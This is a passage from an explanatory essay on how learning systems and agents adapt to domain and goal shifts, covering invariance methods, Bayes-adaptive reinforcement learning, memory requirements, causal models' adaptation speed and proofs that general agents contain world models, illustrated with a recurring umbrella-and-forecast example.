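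Large comparisons of other methods have had similar results. Napoli and Borin tested thirteen training objectives in more than 410,000 experiments on recognizing people's activities from phone sensors. They found that the alternatives to ordinary training rarely gave consistent improvements, while changes to the network's architecture gave clearer gains. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine inputs such as video and sound, and concluded that specialized methods offer only marginal improvements.

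Their results support invariance somewhat more than that conclusion suggests. One method they tested, JAT, trains the network to keep a second network from identifying the domain. With several training domains, JAT had a higher mean accuracy than ordinary training in all ten of their main comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. However, it fell far short of what was possible. In diagnosing motor faults, JAT scored 70.9% and ordinary training 69.9%, while a model trained on the target domain scored 99.9%.

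Some methods that don't rely on invariance beat ordinary training more reliably. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that combining many trained networks generally does so, though each network must be trained. The case for invariance remains strong where a cue varies across the training domains and is likely to reverse, but on standard benchmarks invariance methods have given small gains at best.

### Inferring the domain from context

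Some researchers concluded that the invariance methods discarded too much information. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023), which Lopez-Paz also co-authored, argues that a system should work out which domain it is in from the examples it has already seen there.

In-context risk minimization picks one domain at random during training, draws a series of examples from it, and trains a network to predict each label from the current input and all the earlier inputs, but not the earlier labels. In a new domain, inputs arrive one at a time, and the network's predictions can change as inputs accumulate, although its weights stay fixed.

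The umbrella problem shows why unlabelled inputs can be enough. The forecast is "rain" on 26% of days in A and 74% of days in C, so a newcomer who knows they are in one of the two can tell which from the forecasts, without checking the weather. Suppose they follow today's forecast if most of the earlier ones were "dry", and reverse it if most were "rain". With one earlier forecast, their average daily loss is 1.13, which is worse than under the invariant rule of never carrying an umbrella. The loss falls to 0.98 with three earlier forecasts and 0.81 with nine, so the invariant rule is better only at the start.

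Gupta and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their method makes the same predictions as ordinary training when it has no context. With enough context from a training domain, its loss approaches that of the best predictor for that domain, provided the context reveals what matters about the domain. They tested the method on four image datasets, including FEMNIST, where each domain is one person's handwriting. On FEMNIST, ordinary training scored 79.3%, while their method scored 78.7% with no context, 87.2% with 25 earlier images and 87.8% with 100. For the worst writer, their method scored 70.6% with 100 images, and ordinary training scored 59.0%.

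The other results are less clear evidence of adaptation. On tumor images from different hospitals, the method scored 92.0% with no context and 90.8% with 100 images from the new hospital, while ordinary training scored 68.6%. The whole gain appeared without context, and Gupta and colleagues attribute it to better features learned during training. Most of the gain on a dataset of corrupted photographs also appeared without context, so FEMNIST is the best evidence that the system used context to adjust to a new domain.

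Context can also mislead. One of Gupta and colleagues' theorems covers new domains when the features are Gaussian, but only if each new domain is closer to some training domain than to the mirror image of any training domain, which is that domain with its labels swapped. The town where it rains on 90% of days and the forecast is right 20% of the time is the mirror image of A, so a newcomer who judged it by its forecasts alone would wrongly keep A's policy. Gupta and colleagues also warn that these systems might "zoom in" on harmful correlations that are predictive only in certain domains.

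But they don't give up on invariance altogether. They say smoking does not cause cancer in every context, but the relationship becomes stable once one includes other causes, such as diet and genetics. Similarly, "follow the forecast if most earlier ones were 'dry', otherwise reverse it" is a single rule that works in both A and C. The rule is invariant as a function of the forecast and the history, but not of the forecast alone.

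### A policy that never changes can pass the test

Suppose an examiner moves three people from town A to town C. Ann always follows the forecast, and her daily cost rises from 0.72 to 2.28. Ben never carries an umbrella, and his cost stays at 1. Cara sees a sign with the town's name and starts reversing the forecast, so her cost stays at 0.72. If the examiner measures only the drop in performance, Ben and Cara do equally well, although Ben would have done the same thing in any town.

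Ben's regret is 0.28 and Cara's is zero, but an examiner who allowed a regret of 0.3 would pass them both. The examiner could still tell them apart by what they do after a forecast of "dry". Ben leaves the umbrella at home in both towns, while Cara leaves it at home in A and takes it in C.

The same applies to learned systems. The IRM network that scored 66.9% on Colored MNIST did not change during the test and received no information about the new domain. Its score is evidence of robustness because it shows that the network relied much less on color than the ordinarily trained one did. The score does not show whether the network could have adapted if it had been able to discover that the colors had reversed.

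## Adapting as finding out from experience what changed

Cara reversed the forecast in town C because she knew from a sign where she was. Without the sign, she could work out which town she was in by comparing each forecast with the weather that followed. Suppose she knows she is in A or C, thinks the two equally likely, and sees the weather every day whether or not she carries an umbrella. A forecast is right 80% of the time in A and 20% of the time in C. By Bayes' rule, each correct forecast multiplies the odds of A by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each wrong one divides them by 4.

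If p is her probability of being in A, following the forecast costs 0.72p + 2.28(1 − p) = 2.28 − 1.56p on average. Never carrying the umbrella costs 1, so following is better only when p is above 1.28/1.56, or about 0.82. One correct forecast raises p to 0.80, which is not enough, and two raise it to 0.94. Two wrong forecasts lower p to 0.06, which makes reversing the forecast best.

So her best policy is to keep a running count of correct forecasts minus wrong ones. She follows the forecast if the count is 2 or more, reverses it if the count is −2 or less, and otherwise leaves the umbrella at home. Her average loss in either town is 1 on the first two days, 0.87 on the third and 0.74 on the eleventh, close to the 0.72 she would average if she knew the town. By the eleventh day, she has a 97% chance of following the forecast if she is in A, or of reversing it if she is in C.

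Cara uses one policy throughout, but it isn't a *fixed policy*, because it uses evidence about the domain. On this view, an agent adapts by learning about its new environment while acting in it.

The method can fail if the list of possible towns omits the real one. If Cara considers only A and C but has moved to B, the forecasts will be right 80% of the time, and she will become almost certain she is in A. She will then follow the forecast, with a regret of 0.32 a day for as long as she stays. Rain on six days in ten is strong evidence against both towns, but it doesn't affect her count because A and C are equally dry.

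### Acting well in a hidden domain

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe an environment as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function R. In a hidden-domain problem, the environment is one of a family of such processes, and the agent doesn't know which one.

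Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, set out the standard way to define good behavior here, the *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. The agent starts with a prior over the possible processes and updates it after every step:

b_t = p(R, T | s₀, a₀, r₁, s₁, …, s_t).

Here s, a and r are the states, actions and rewards so far, and b_t is the agent's belief. In a pure domain shift, R is known and only T is uncertain. Under this policy, the agent chooses an action based on both s_t and b_t, so it can act differently in the same state after a different history. For Cara, s_t is today's forecast and b_t is the number p.

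The *Bayes-optimal* policy has the highest expected total reward over the time available, averaged over the prior. It gives up immediate reward for information only if the information is likely to bring at least that much extra reward in the time left. Its expected reward can't exceed that of an agent that knows the domain from the start.

A belief over every possible transition function would be unmanageable, so researchers often assume that domains differ in only a few respects. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) assumes that a limited number of hidden parameters, if known, would fully specify the dynamics. Killian (2017), in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a robot swinging a bat of unknown length and mass. The robot has only two numbers to estimate, so what it learns from one swing helps it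 predict others. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs Transferable Model-based RL in a Handful of Trials* (2020) also lets hidden parameters affect the rewards, so the domain and the task can shift together.

Computing the Bayes-optimal policy exactly is feasible only for very small problems. A common shortcut is posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one possible domain from its belief, acts for a while as if that domain were the true one, updates its belief and draws again. Zintgraf and colleagues show that this can waste many steps in a small grid where the agent has to find a target in one of several squares. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the squares in an efficient order, while the posterior sampler repeatedly picks a square and takes the shortest route there, often crossing the same squares twice. Each agent gets six episodes of 15 steps. From the second episode on, the Bayes-optimal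 agent does as well as an agent that knows the target's position, while the posterior sampler needs all six episodes to reach that level.

Their method, variBAD, learns to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy by practising on many domains. A recurrent network, which updates an internal memory at each step, reads the history and produces a probability distribution over a short vector that stands for the domain. During training, another network uses this vector to predict the states and rewards of the whole episode, including the part still to come, so the vector has to hold information about places the agent hasn't visited. The policy network takes the current state and the distribution as input. In the grid, from the third episode onward, variBAD performs as well as the informed agent. Its weights don't change during the test, so all the adaptation happens in its memory.

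A recurrent network can in principle learn to do this without a separate belief. However, *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that such networks may struggle when exploration takes a long time and looks very different from the behavior that earns rewards. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses this problem by adding an exploration bonus calculated from variBAD's belief vector.

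### What must the agent remember?

A Bayesian belief is enough for optimal behavior but may not be necessary, since Cara manages with a single running count. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) ask what any successful agent has to store, whatever its design. Unlike the policy oracle, their agent gets no description of the shift and sees only its own history.

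They first set aside differences that don't matter for action. Two domains are *control-equivalent* if, for every goal under study and every state, the same actions are near-optimal in both. Town A and the town where it rains on 12% of days are control-equivalent for someone who wants to stay dry, so that person doesn't need to remember which town they are in.

An agent may not need memory even when domains aren't control-equivalent. If an umbrella and a raincoat both work well in one town but only the umbrella works in another, the person can carry the umbrella in both. Yamin and colleagues therefore look for a *shared bottleneck*, a state that near-optimal policies are likely to reach in both domains and where every good action in one domain is bad in the other. Towns A and B have something like this on mornings when the forecast is "dry" and the best action differs between them.

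Their theorem concerns an agent whose loss of value, compared with the best policy for each domain, is at most ε_opt in every domain and for every goal. Three other quantities matter. Near-optimal policies reach the bottleneck with probability at least ρ. Good actions there are better than the others by at least ε_gap. The discount factor γ reduces the value of a reward by that factor for each step of delay. If the agent reaches the bottleneck at step t₁ in domain 1 and t₂ in domain 2, then

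TV(M₁, M₂) ≥ 1 − η₁ − η₂, where η_i = ε_opt / (ρ · γ^(t_i) · ε_gap).

M₁ and M₂ are the distributions of the agent's memory at the bottleneck in the two domains. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

The proof bounds how often the agent can choose a wrong action at the bottleneck. Each wrong action loses at least ε_gap, so an agent with a small total loss chooses one with probability at most η₁ in domain 1 and η₂ in domain 2. Domain 1's good actions are all bad in domain 2, so the agent picks from them with probability at least 1 − η₁ in domain 1 but at most η₂ in domain 2. The state and the goal are the same in both domains, so only the memory can account for the difference.

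Suppose near-optimal policies reach the bottleneck with probability 0.9 after ten steps, γ is 0.99, and a good action is better by 0.5. If the agent's loss is at most 0.05, each η is 0.05/(0.9 × 0.904 × 0.5) = 0.123, and the distance is at least 0.75. If the domains were equally likely beforehand, someone who could inspect the agent's memory at the bottleneck could then name the right one at least 88% of the time. The bound weakens as the loss grows and reaches zero at a loss of about 0.2.

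This shows that the memories differ, but the difference could be as simple as a single label. A second theorem gives a condition under which the memory also contains a model of what each action does. Yamin and colleagues add simple test goals, such as being in a particular square on the next step. The value of an action for that goal is the probability that it leads to that square. If one can predict the values of all such goals from the memory to within ε_val, one can also decode the probabilities of the next state from it, with an error of at most 2(ε_val + ε_span), where ε_span measures the mismatch between the test goals and the predictions one wants to make. The theorem assumes that the memory holds the answers to the test goals and doesn't derive this from the agent's success at its ordinary goals, which limits the result.

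In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a related result that requires good performance only on average. His agents bet on whether an event will happen after a given series of actions. Suppose Cara has to bet on whether tomorrow's forecast will be right. If she can't remember anything that distinguishes A from C, she has to make the same bet in both. Betting "right" wins 80% of the time in A but only 20% in C, where the opposite bet would have won 80%. With that bet, she loses none of the achievable success in A and three quarters of it in C, or 37.5% on average.

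In Nayebi's general bound, the average loss, as a share of the best possible success rate, is at least q · 2g/(1 + 2g). Here q is the share of test cases in which the agent treats two histories alike when they call for opposite bets, and g is how far the chances of winning are from 50%. For Cara, q is 1 and g is 0.3, which gives exactly 37.5%. If her memory failed in only a fifth of the test cases, the bound would be 7.5%.

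### The fork experiment

Yamin and colleagues tested their theorems in ForkWorld, a small T-shaped grid. A corridor leads to a fork, with one arm going up and the other down. The agent sees its position and which end it has to reach. In half the episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and nothing in the corridor reveals this. Reaching the correct end gives a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. An agent that commits to one arm without checking succeeds half the time.

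They trained each of six kinds of agent eight times, for 5,000 episodes each time. They checked whether a simple classifier could identify the domain from the agent's internal state at the fork, and whether a small network could predict the agent's next square from that state and the chosen action. The last column gives this network's error rate and, in brackets, the error rate from always guessing the most common square.

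| Agent | Success rate | Domain identified after a first visit | Error in predicting the next square |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Window of three observations and two actions | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 (0.47) |
| Recurrent, sees states | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Recurrent, sees states and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 (0.48) |
| Told the domain, no memory | 1.00 | – | 0.00 (0.50) |
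| Told the domain, recurrent | 0.78 | – | 0.00 (0.52) |

On the first visit to the fork, the classifier did no better than chance (0.48) for any of the four agents that weren't told the domain. The agents with memory could learn the domain only by stepping into an arm, seeing which way they moved and coming back. The agent without memory did even worse than it would have by always choosing the same arm, because its training had pushed it toward opposite moves at the fork and it often failed to leave it before time ran out.

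The recurrent agent that knew the domain succeeded no more often than the best recurrent agent that didn't. The recurrent agents therefore probably fell short because they are hard to train, not because they failed to work out the domain. The differences among the three agents with memory are too small to mean much, since the standard errors are around 0.1.

The experiment supports the general idea that agents need memory, but it doesn't quite test the first theorem. The theorem compares an agent with the best policy for a known domain, but no agent can know the domain on its first visit to the fork. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, an agent's safest option is to pick a direction at random and turn back if it's the wrong one. This loses about 0.019 on average in each domain, while the theorem requires a loss below about 0.009. A closer test would put the evidence before the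 fork, for instance by adding a bend in the corridor that requires a vertical move.

### Tracking the state and the domain together

The agent in ForkWorld always knows its position. Often, though, an agent is uncertain about both its current state and the domain, and the two uncertainties affect each other. Suppose the wind blows on half of all days, and there is a 10% chance that the wind gauge has jammed on "no wind". A reading of "no wind" then has three possible explanations:

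| | Calm | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge works | 0.45 | 0 |
| Gauge jammed | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Dividing by the total of 0.55 gives an 18% chance that the gauge has jammed and a 9% chance that it is windy. The agent has to store the whole table, because if it stored only these two numbers and treated the events as independent, it would put the chance of both at less than 2%, when it is 9%.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* applies this to environments whose state the agent can only partly observe. It keeps a joint belief b(s, σ) over the state s and the shift σ. After taking action a and observing o′, the agent updates it to

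b′(s′, σ) ∝ O(s′, o′) · Σ_s b(s, σ) · Π_i T_i(v_i | a, pa_i; σ).

Each state s′ is a list of variables v_i, and T_i is the mechanism that sets v_i from its causes pa_i. O(s′, o′) is 1 if the observation is compatible with the new state and 0 otherwise. A shift changes some of the T_i, so the agent can work out which part of its environment has changed. The paper's example is a delivery rover that moves to a place with different friction or visibility. If the rover learned only that its deliveries were taking longer, it wouldn't know whether to drive more slowly or clean its camera.

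The main theorem is that the value of acting optimally over a fixed number of steps is a piecewise linear and convex function of the joint belief. Cara's problem has the same form. The expected cost of each of her policies is a straight line in p: 2.28 − 1.56p for following the forecast, 0.72 + 1.56p for reversing it, and 1 for never carrying. She picks the policy with the lowest expected cost, so her cost as a function of p has three straight pieces that meet at about 0.18 and 0.82. Standard planning algorithms for partly observed environments rely on this shape, so they can still be used when the domain is unknown. However, the number of pieces can grow very quickly, and the paper reports no experiments.

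These methods mostly assume that the domain stays the same while the agent learns. If the domain changes, old evidence can slow the agent down. After 20 days in A, Cara will on average have seen 12 more correct forecasts than wrong ones. If the forecaster then becomes as bad as C's, her odds will take about another 20 days to return to even.

She can avoid this by assuming a 2% chance each day that the forecaster has switched. Her probability for A at the start of a day then never rises above 98%, and two wrong forecasts in a row are enough to make her stop following. The drawback is that she will also stop when two wrong forecasts in a row happen by chance in A. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) addresses the same problem in learned systems by detecting changes in the hidden parameters during an episode and giving the result to the system's model of its environment.

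### Do causal models adapt faster?

Cara learned quickly because she had only two towns to choose between. A learner without such a list has to adjust its estimates gradually, and its speed may depend on how it stores what it knows. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that, among models that fit the old data equally well, the one with the correct causal structure adapts fastest. They reasoned that a causal model has fewer parts to correct if most changes are local, an assumption that *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) calls the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis.

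Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that this isn't always true. They studied a cause X and an effect Y, each with K possible values. The causal model stores P(X) and P(Y | X), while the reversed model stores P(Y) and P(X | Y). Both fit the original data perfectly, then update their parameters after each new observation. Le Priol and colleagues prove that after T observations, the expected error is at most

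(δ/c + cB²) / (2√T),

where c sets the learning rate, B limits the size of each update, and δ is the squared distance between the model's old parameters and the best new ones. Only δ differs between the two models, so the one that starts closer should usually learn faster. Their experiments bore this out.

In the umbrella problem, X is rain and Y is the forecast. The table gives δ for four changes from town A, using Le Priol and colleagues' measure, with the smaller distance in bold.

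| Change from town A | Causal model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|
| Town B: more rain | **3.39** | 7.60 |
| Town C: forecasts reversed | **7.69** | 9.88 |
| Display shows "rain" at random on half of days | **1.92** | 2.47 |
| Display shows "rain" at random on one day in ten | 6.75 | **2.58** |

The odds of rain rise by a factor of 13.5 in the move to B. The causal model needs this correction once, but the reversed model needs it separately for each forecast, along with a change to its probability of a "rain" forecast. Le Priol and colleagues prove that when only the cause changes, the reversed model's distance is always at least K times the causal model's.

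When the display becomes random, the causal model has to learn the display's new frequency twice, once for rainy days and once for dry days. The reversed model learns it once, but also has to learn that the display no longer helps predict rain. The new frequency determines which model is closer, and at one day in ten the reversed model is clearly closer.

The experiments used variables with 20 values and 100 randomly generated cases for each setting. With one way of generating the cases, the causal model learned faster when the cause changed, and the reversed model learned faster when the effect changed. The causal model was still ahead on average when both kinds of change were equally common. With another way, the causal model had a slight advantage when the cause changed, and neither model had an advantage when the effect changed.

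Later work mostly favors causal models, with similar exceptions. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) reports that causal models were the fastest and most robust when adapting from a few examples, in tests where the researchers supplied the causal variables. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a third variable, such as a person's sex. Its causal model usually starts at least as close to the new optimum as the reversed model does, but the reversed model can be faster when the change exceeds a certain range.

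*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) examines how far causal knowledge can reduce the number of labelled examples needed from the new domain. If the learner knows some sets of inputs whose relationship to the target may have stayed the same, it can choose among a few candidate models instead of fitting a new one. In favorable cases with d inputs, the number of examples needed for an error within ε of the best falls from the order of d/ε to the order of d, which is about a hundredfold reduction for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. It takes many examples to tell the candidates apart when the shift is small, but only a few when it is large and they perform very differently, so causal knowledge helps most with large shifts.

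*Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) also offers some evidence from robotics. It changed how strongly a simulated wheeled robot responded to its controls, without giving the robot's model the timing or size of the change. The model's one-step prediction error rose by 0.010 when the change affected turning and by 0.016 when it affected forward speed. Turning directly affects only the robot's heading, while speed affects both of its position coordinates. Each change thus increased error only in the variables downstream of it, as one would expect from a causal model.

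### The cost of finding out

Cara saw the weather whatever she did, so she gave up nothing to get her evidence. Suppose a clerk also offers to tell her the name of the town for a price of 1. Knowing it would save her 0.28 over a one-day stay, so she should refuse, but 1.03 over six days, so she should accept. At a price of 1.5 she should refuse however long she stays, because knowing the name never saves her more than about 1.27 in total.

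In ForkWorld, the agent has to act to get its evidence, but a step the wrong way wastes only two moves and loses 0.02 in step penalties. The loss is small because each arm is three squares long, so the agent can turn around before it reaches the wrong end. If the arms were only one square long, the first wrong step would end the episode, and no agent could succeed more than half the time on average, however good its memory.

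Now suppose that reaching the wrong end gives a reward of −10 and waiting at the fork gives 0. If the agent thinks the two domains equally likely, trying an arm has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent waits and never finds out which domain it is in. It should try an arm only if it is already at least 91% sure of the controls. In one theorem, on recovering a model of a fully observed environment from an agent's choices, Nayebi rules out such traps by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

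When mistakes are this harmful, the agent needs another source of evidence. The warehouse robot can test a wet floor by braking gently in an empty aisle before driving at full speed near the shelves. The doctor on the new ward can ask colleagues. If no safe test exists and nobody can describe the change, a cautious rule that works tolerably in every likely domain may be the best option.

Engineers can also let a system make its early mistakes in simulation, where they do no harm. VariBAD learns how to explore this way, from a large set of training domains. But Zintgraf and colleagues assume that the new domain comes from the same distribution as the training domains. A robot that has practised only on dry and wet floors may brake gently on ice, conclude that the floor is wet, and drive off too fast.

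## Whether new goals or new environments make the better test

An agent with a single goal can pass a test of adaptation through preparation alone. Someone who wants to stay dry could carry a card that lists the best policy for every town. They would have no regret anywhere, but the card would be useless if they wanted to fly a kite. This is a reason to test adaptation by changing the goal and keeping the environment fixed.

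François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a more general version of the argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can produce skill at any one task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score can reflect their work and shows little about how well the system could learn something else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. His formula gives a system more credit for tasks that differ more from what it has met before, and less credit the more knowledge it started with and the more experience it needed.

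A new task in Chollet's sense usually brings both a new environment and a new goal. Someone who moves from chess to Go gets a different board and a different way to win. To see what new goals test by themselves, one has to keep the environment the same.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that act over many steps. The environment is a Markov decision process with goals instead of a reward function. A simple goal specifies some states or actions and when they should occur (now, at the next step, or eventually). A longer goal is a list of simple goals to achieve in order, and its *depth* is the length of the list. A goal can also be a choice between lists, in which case its depth is the length of the longest list.

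In one example, a maintenance robot faced with a broken machine can either carry out a series of repairs, each with the right result, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. If the repairs are difficult, it should look for an engineer, but if engineers are hard to find, it may do better to try the repairs.

The agent sees the whole state and receives the goal as an input. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is the agent's *failure rate*. If the best policy deals with the broken machine 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time.

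Richens and colleagues prove that one can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the policy of any such agent. If a transition has a true probability of p, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a probability of p = 0.5, a failure rate of δ = 0.1 and goals of depth n = 51, the bound is about 0.105. Increasing the depth to 201 would halve it. Raising the failure rate to 0.5 at depth 51 would increase the bound only to 0.141. But the agent may know very little about rare events. At p = 0.01, with δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the bound is 0.021, or twice the probability itself.

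The proof gives the agent goals that work like bets. Suppose the warehouse robot skids with probability 0.3 whenever it brakes at a certain corner. It meets its goal if it either flashes a green light and then brakes there ten times with at most k skids, or flashes a red light and then brakes there ten times with more than k skids. It has to choose a light before it starts braking.

The chance of staying within the limit is 38% when k is 2, so red is better, and 65% when k is 3, so green is better. An observer who raises k from zero and watches for the light to change learns that the median number of skids is 3, and so estimates the chance of a skid at 3/10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.4 might switch at 2, giving an estimate of 0.2. More attempts give a finer estimate, but each one adds two to the depth, because the robot has to get to the corner and then see the result.

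This only works if the robot can always get back to the corner, so the theorem assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other. It also assumes finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities.

Agents whose goals all concern the next step only have to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed. That action might nearly always work or hardly ever work. Richens and colleagues prove that even a policy that is optimal for every such goal puts no limit on any transition probability.

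This result depends on the goals being all-or-nothing. The umbrella problem also involves a single decision with an immediate outcome, but its outcomes have penalties that can vary. Suppose a person in town A always makes the best choice as the penalty for getting wet rises from 10. After a forecast of "dry", they start carrying the umbrella once that penalty passes 74. Carrying it has a penalty of 2, so the chance of rain after that forecast must be 2/74, or 2.7%. Varying the penalty for getting wet reveals this person's knowledge just as varying k reveals the robot's.

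### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in each state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

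| Maximum depth of the goals | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth beyond 50 hardly helps, probably because the agents have limited experience. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 steps give about 100 tries of each. An estimate of a 20% chance from 100 tries will be off by about 0.03 on average. With 500 steps, there are only about five tries of each, and the average error rises to about 0.13. The procedure seems to have recovered what the agents believed, including their mistakes.

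Every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any agent. The procedure still worked because the agents' average regret was low. The experiment is good evidence that one can extract a model from an agent's choices, but it is weak evidence that a system trained without a model would acquire one, because these agents all planned with an explicit model from the start.

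*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly between actions, as long as their failure rate is below one half. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between green and red succeeds half the time whatever its chance of skidding, so its failure rate is never above one half, and nothing can be learned from its choices. Randomness also weakens the bound for agents that fail less often. For p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 attempts (a depth of 51), the bound rises from 0.105 to 0.189.

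More surprisingly, the extension covers agents that can see only part of the state, or none of it, so even an agent with no idea where it is has to know how its environment works. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require no skill after the first action. The robot only has to know which light to flash, because if it then wanders at random, it will eventually brake at the corner the required number of times, even without noticing.

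The goals here refer to the true states. If they referred only to the agent's observations, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes also suggests that the result might not hold if the agent had to hurry, because wandering at random would then be a poor strategy.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent has to be good at. The ten-attempt goal above covers all 1,024 sequences of skids and safe stops, but a choice between two sequences is enough. For example, the robot could choose between skidding once and stopping safely several times in a row. If the skid probability is 0.3, it should prefer one skid to four safe stops, which have a 24% chance, but not to three, which have a 34% chance. From these two choices, an observer can infer that the skid probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

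Few people would think of such goals if asked what a warehouse robot should be able to do. A robot could be excellent at delivering parcels and finding its charger without knowing whether to expect more than seven skids in 25 stops. The theorem is strongest as a claim about agents that are competent at *every* goal up to some depth, because those goals include the bets. It gives much less support to the idea that a handful of ordinary new goals makes a demanding test.

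### Where does the environment end and the goal begin?

Researchers don't agree on which changes count as changes of goal. In *A Survey on Transfer Learning* (2010), Sinno Jialin Pan and Qiang Yang define a domain as the possible inputs and how often each occurs, {X, P(X)}, and a task as the possible labels and how likely each label is for a given input, {Y, P(Y | X)}.

Suppose the input is the forecast and the label is whether it rains. In a move from A to C, the share of "rain" forecasts rises from 26% to 74%, so the domain changes. The chance of rain after a "rain" forecast falls from 31% to 3%, so the task changes too. If the person instead starts carrying a manuscript, the consequences of a mistake change, but the domain and the task don't, because the weather and the forecasts are the same as before.

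In an influence diagram, only the utility belongs to the task, so Richens and Everitt would count the move to C as a domain shift and the manuscript as a task shift. In reinforcement learning, however, "task" often means a whole Markov decision process, including its dynamics and rewards. Zintgraf and colleagues use the word this way for variBAD's training problems, so a slippery floor and a new destination would each count as a new task for the robot.

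| Change | Transfer learning | Influence diagrams | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A to town C | Domain and task | Domain | Task |
| "Rain" forecasts become more common, but each forecast means what it did before | Domain | Domain | Task |
| The manuscript | Neither | Task | Task |

In a paper on "adapting to new tasks", the only difference between tasks may therefore be the friction of the floor, and readers have to check the experiment to know what changed.

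Even within a single convention, whether a change counts as a task shift or a domain shift can depend on which variables the diagram includes. Suppose we add a variable to the umbrella diagram for whether the manuscript is in the bag, and let the penalty for getting wet be 100 if it is and 10 if it isn't. The utility function is then the same in both cases. When the person starts taking the manuscript to work, a variable in their environment changes from "no" to "yes", so what was a task shift is now a domain shift. Richens and colleagues' agents already work somewhat like this, because they receive their goal as an input.

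The relabelling doesn't change the best policy, which is still to carry the umbrella every day, its cost, or how much of the person's knowledge remains true. The new variable has an arrow to the cost but none to the weather or the forecast, so the old records still predict the chance of rain well. After a move to B or C, they would be misleading. For a test of adaptation, it matters more whether a change makes the agent's predictions wrong than whether the examiner calls it a change of goal.

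With both new goals and new environments, it also matters whether the agent is told about the change. People who set a new goal usually announce it, while an environment can change without warning, as when a floor gets wet. But some new goals go unannounced, and an employee, for example, may have to guess what a new manager wants.

One can only relabel goals that somebody thought of in advance, because the utility function has to cover each of them. If the person takes up kite flying, their utility depends on the wind, which isn't in the diagram, and a local intervention can't add it.

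### Do new environments demand more knowledge?

Richens and colleagues claim that adapting to new domains requires strictly more knowledge of the environment than adapting to new goals. Their argument uses a state in which two variables change at the same step and one affects the other. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each combination of values is after each action, but these probabilities are almost always compatible with either variable being the cause.

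For example, suppose a robot works in a warehouse with a pump and a floor that is sometimes wet. On 40% of days the pump is on and the floor is wet, and on another 40% the pump is off and the floor is dry. On 10% the pump is on but the floor is dry, and on the remaining 10% the pump is off but the floor is wet. These odds are the same every day, whatever the robot does. The robot can use them to plan for any goal that involves the pump and the floor, without knowing whether the pump leaks onto the floor or water on the floor switches on the pump.

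Then an electrician disconnects the pump. If the pump was leaking, the floor will now be wet on 20% of days. If the water was switching on the pump, the floor will still be wet on 50% of days. The robot's figures fit both explanations, so it can't tell how carefully it will have to drive.

The umbrella problem has a similar gap. A person who makes the best choice in A at every possible penalty must know the chance of rain after each forecast, but could still wrongly believe that the forecast affects the weather. Nothing in A would correct them, whatever the penalty, and they would choose badly once an outside cause brought extra rain.

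This shows that success with new goals doesn't guarantee success in new domains. But Richens and Everitt argued in 2024 that the optimal policies for all domain shifts do determine the optimal policies for all task shifts. By their theorem, an observer can reconstruct a causal model from an agent's policies in all the shifted domains, then use it to work out the best policy for a different goal. So if someone stayed dry as efficiently as possible in every conceivable town, an observer could work out from their behavior what to do about the manuscript.

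The reconstructed model, however, covers only the variables that influence the original utility. If wind has no effect on whether people get wet, someone can have perfect policies for staying dry without knowing anything about wind, and an observer couldn't use those policies to work out when to fly a kite. So "all task shifts" has to mean all new goals that depend only on the variables that mattered for the old one.

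The two papers also study different kinds of agent:

| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The environment | The goal |
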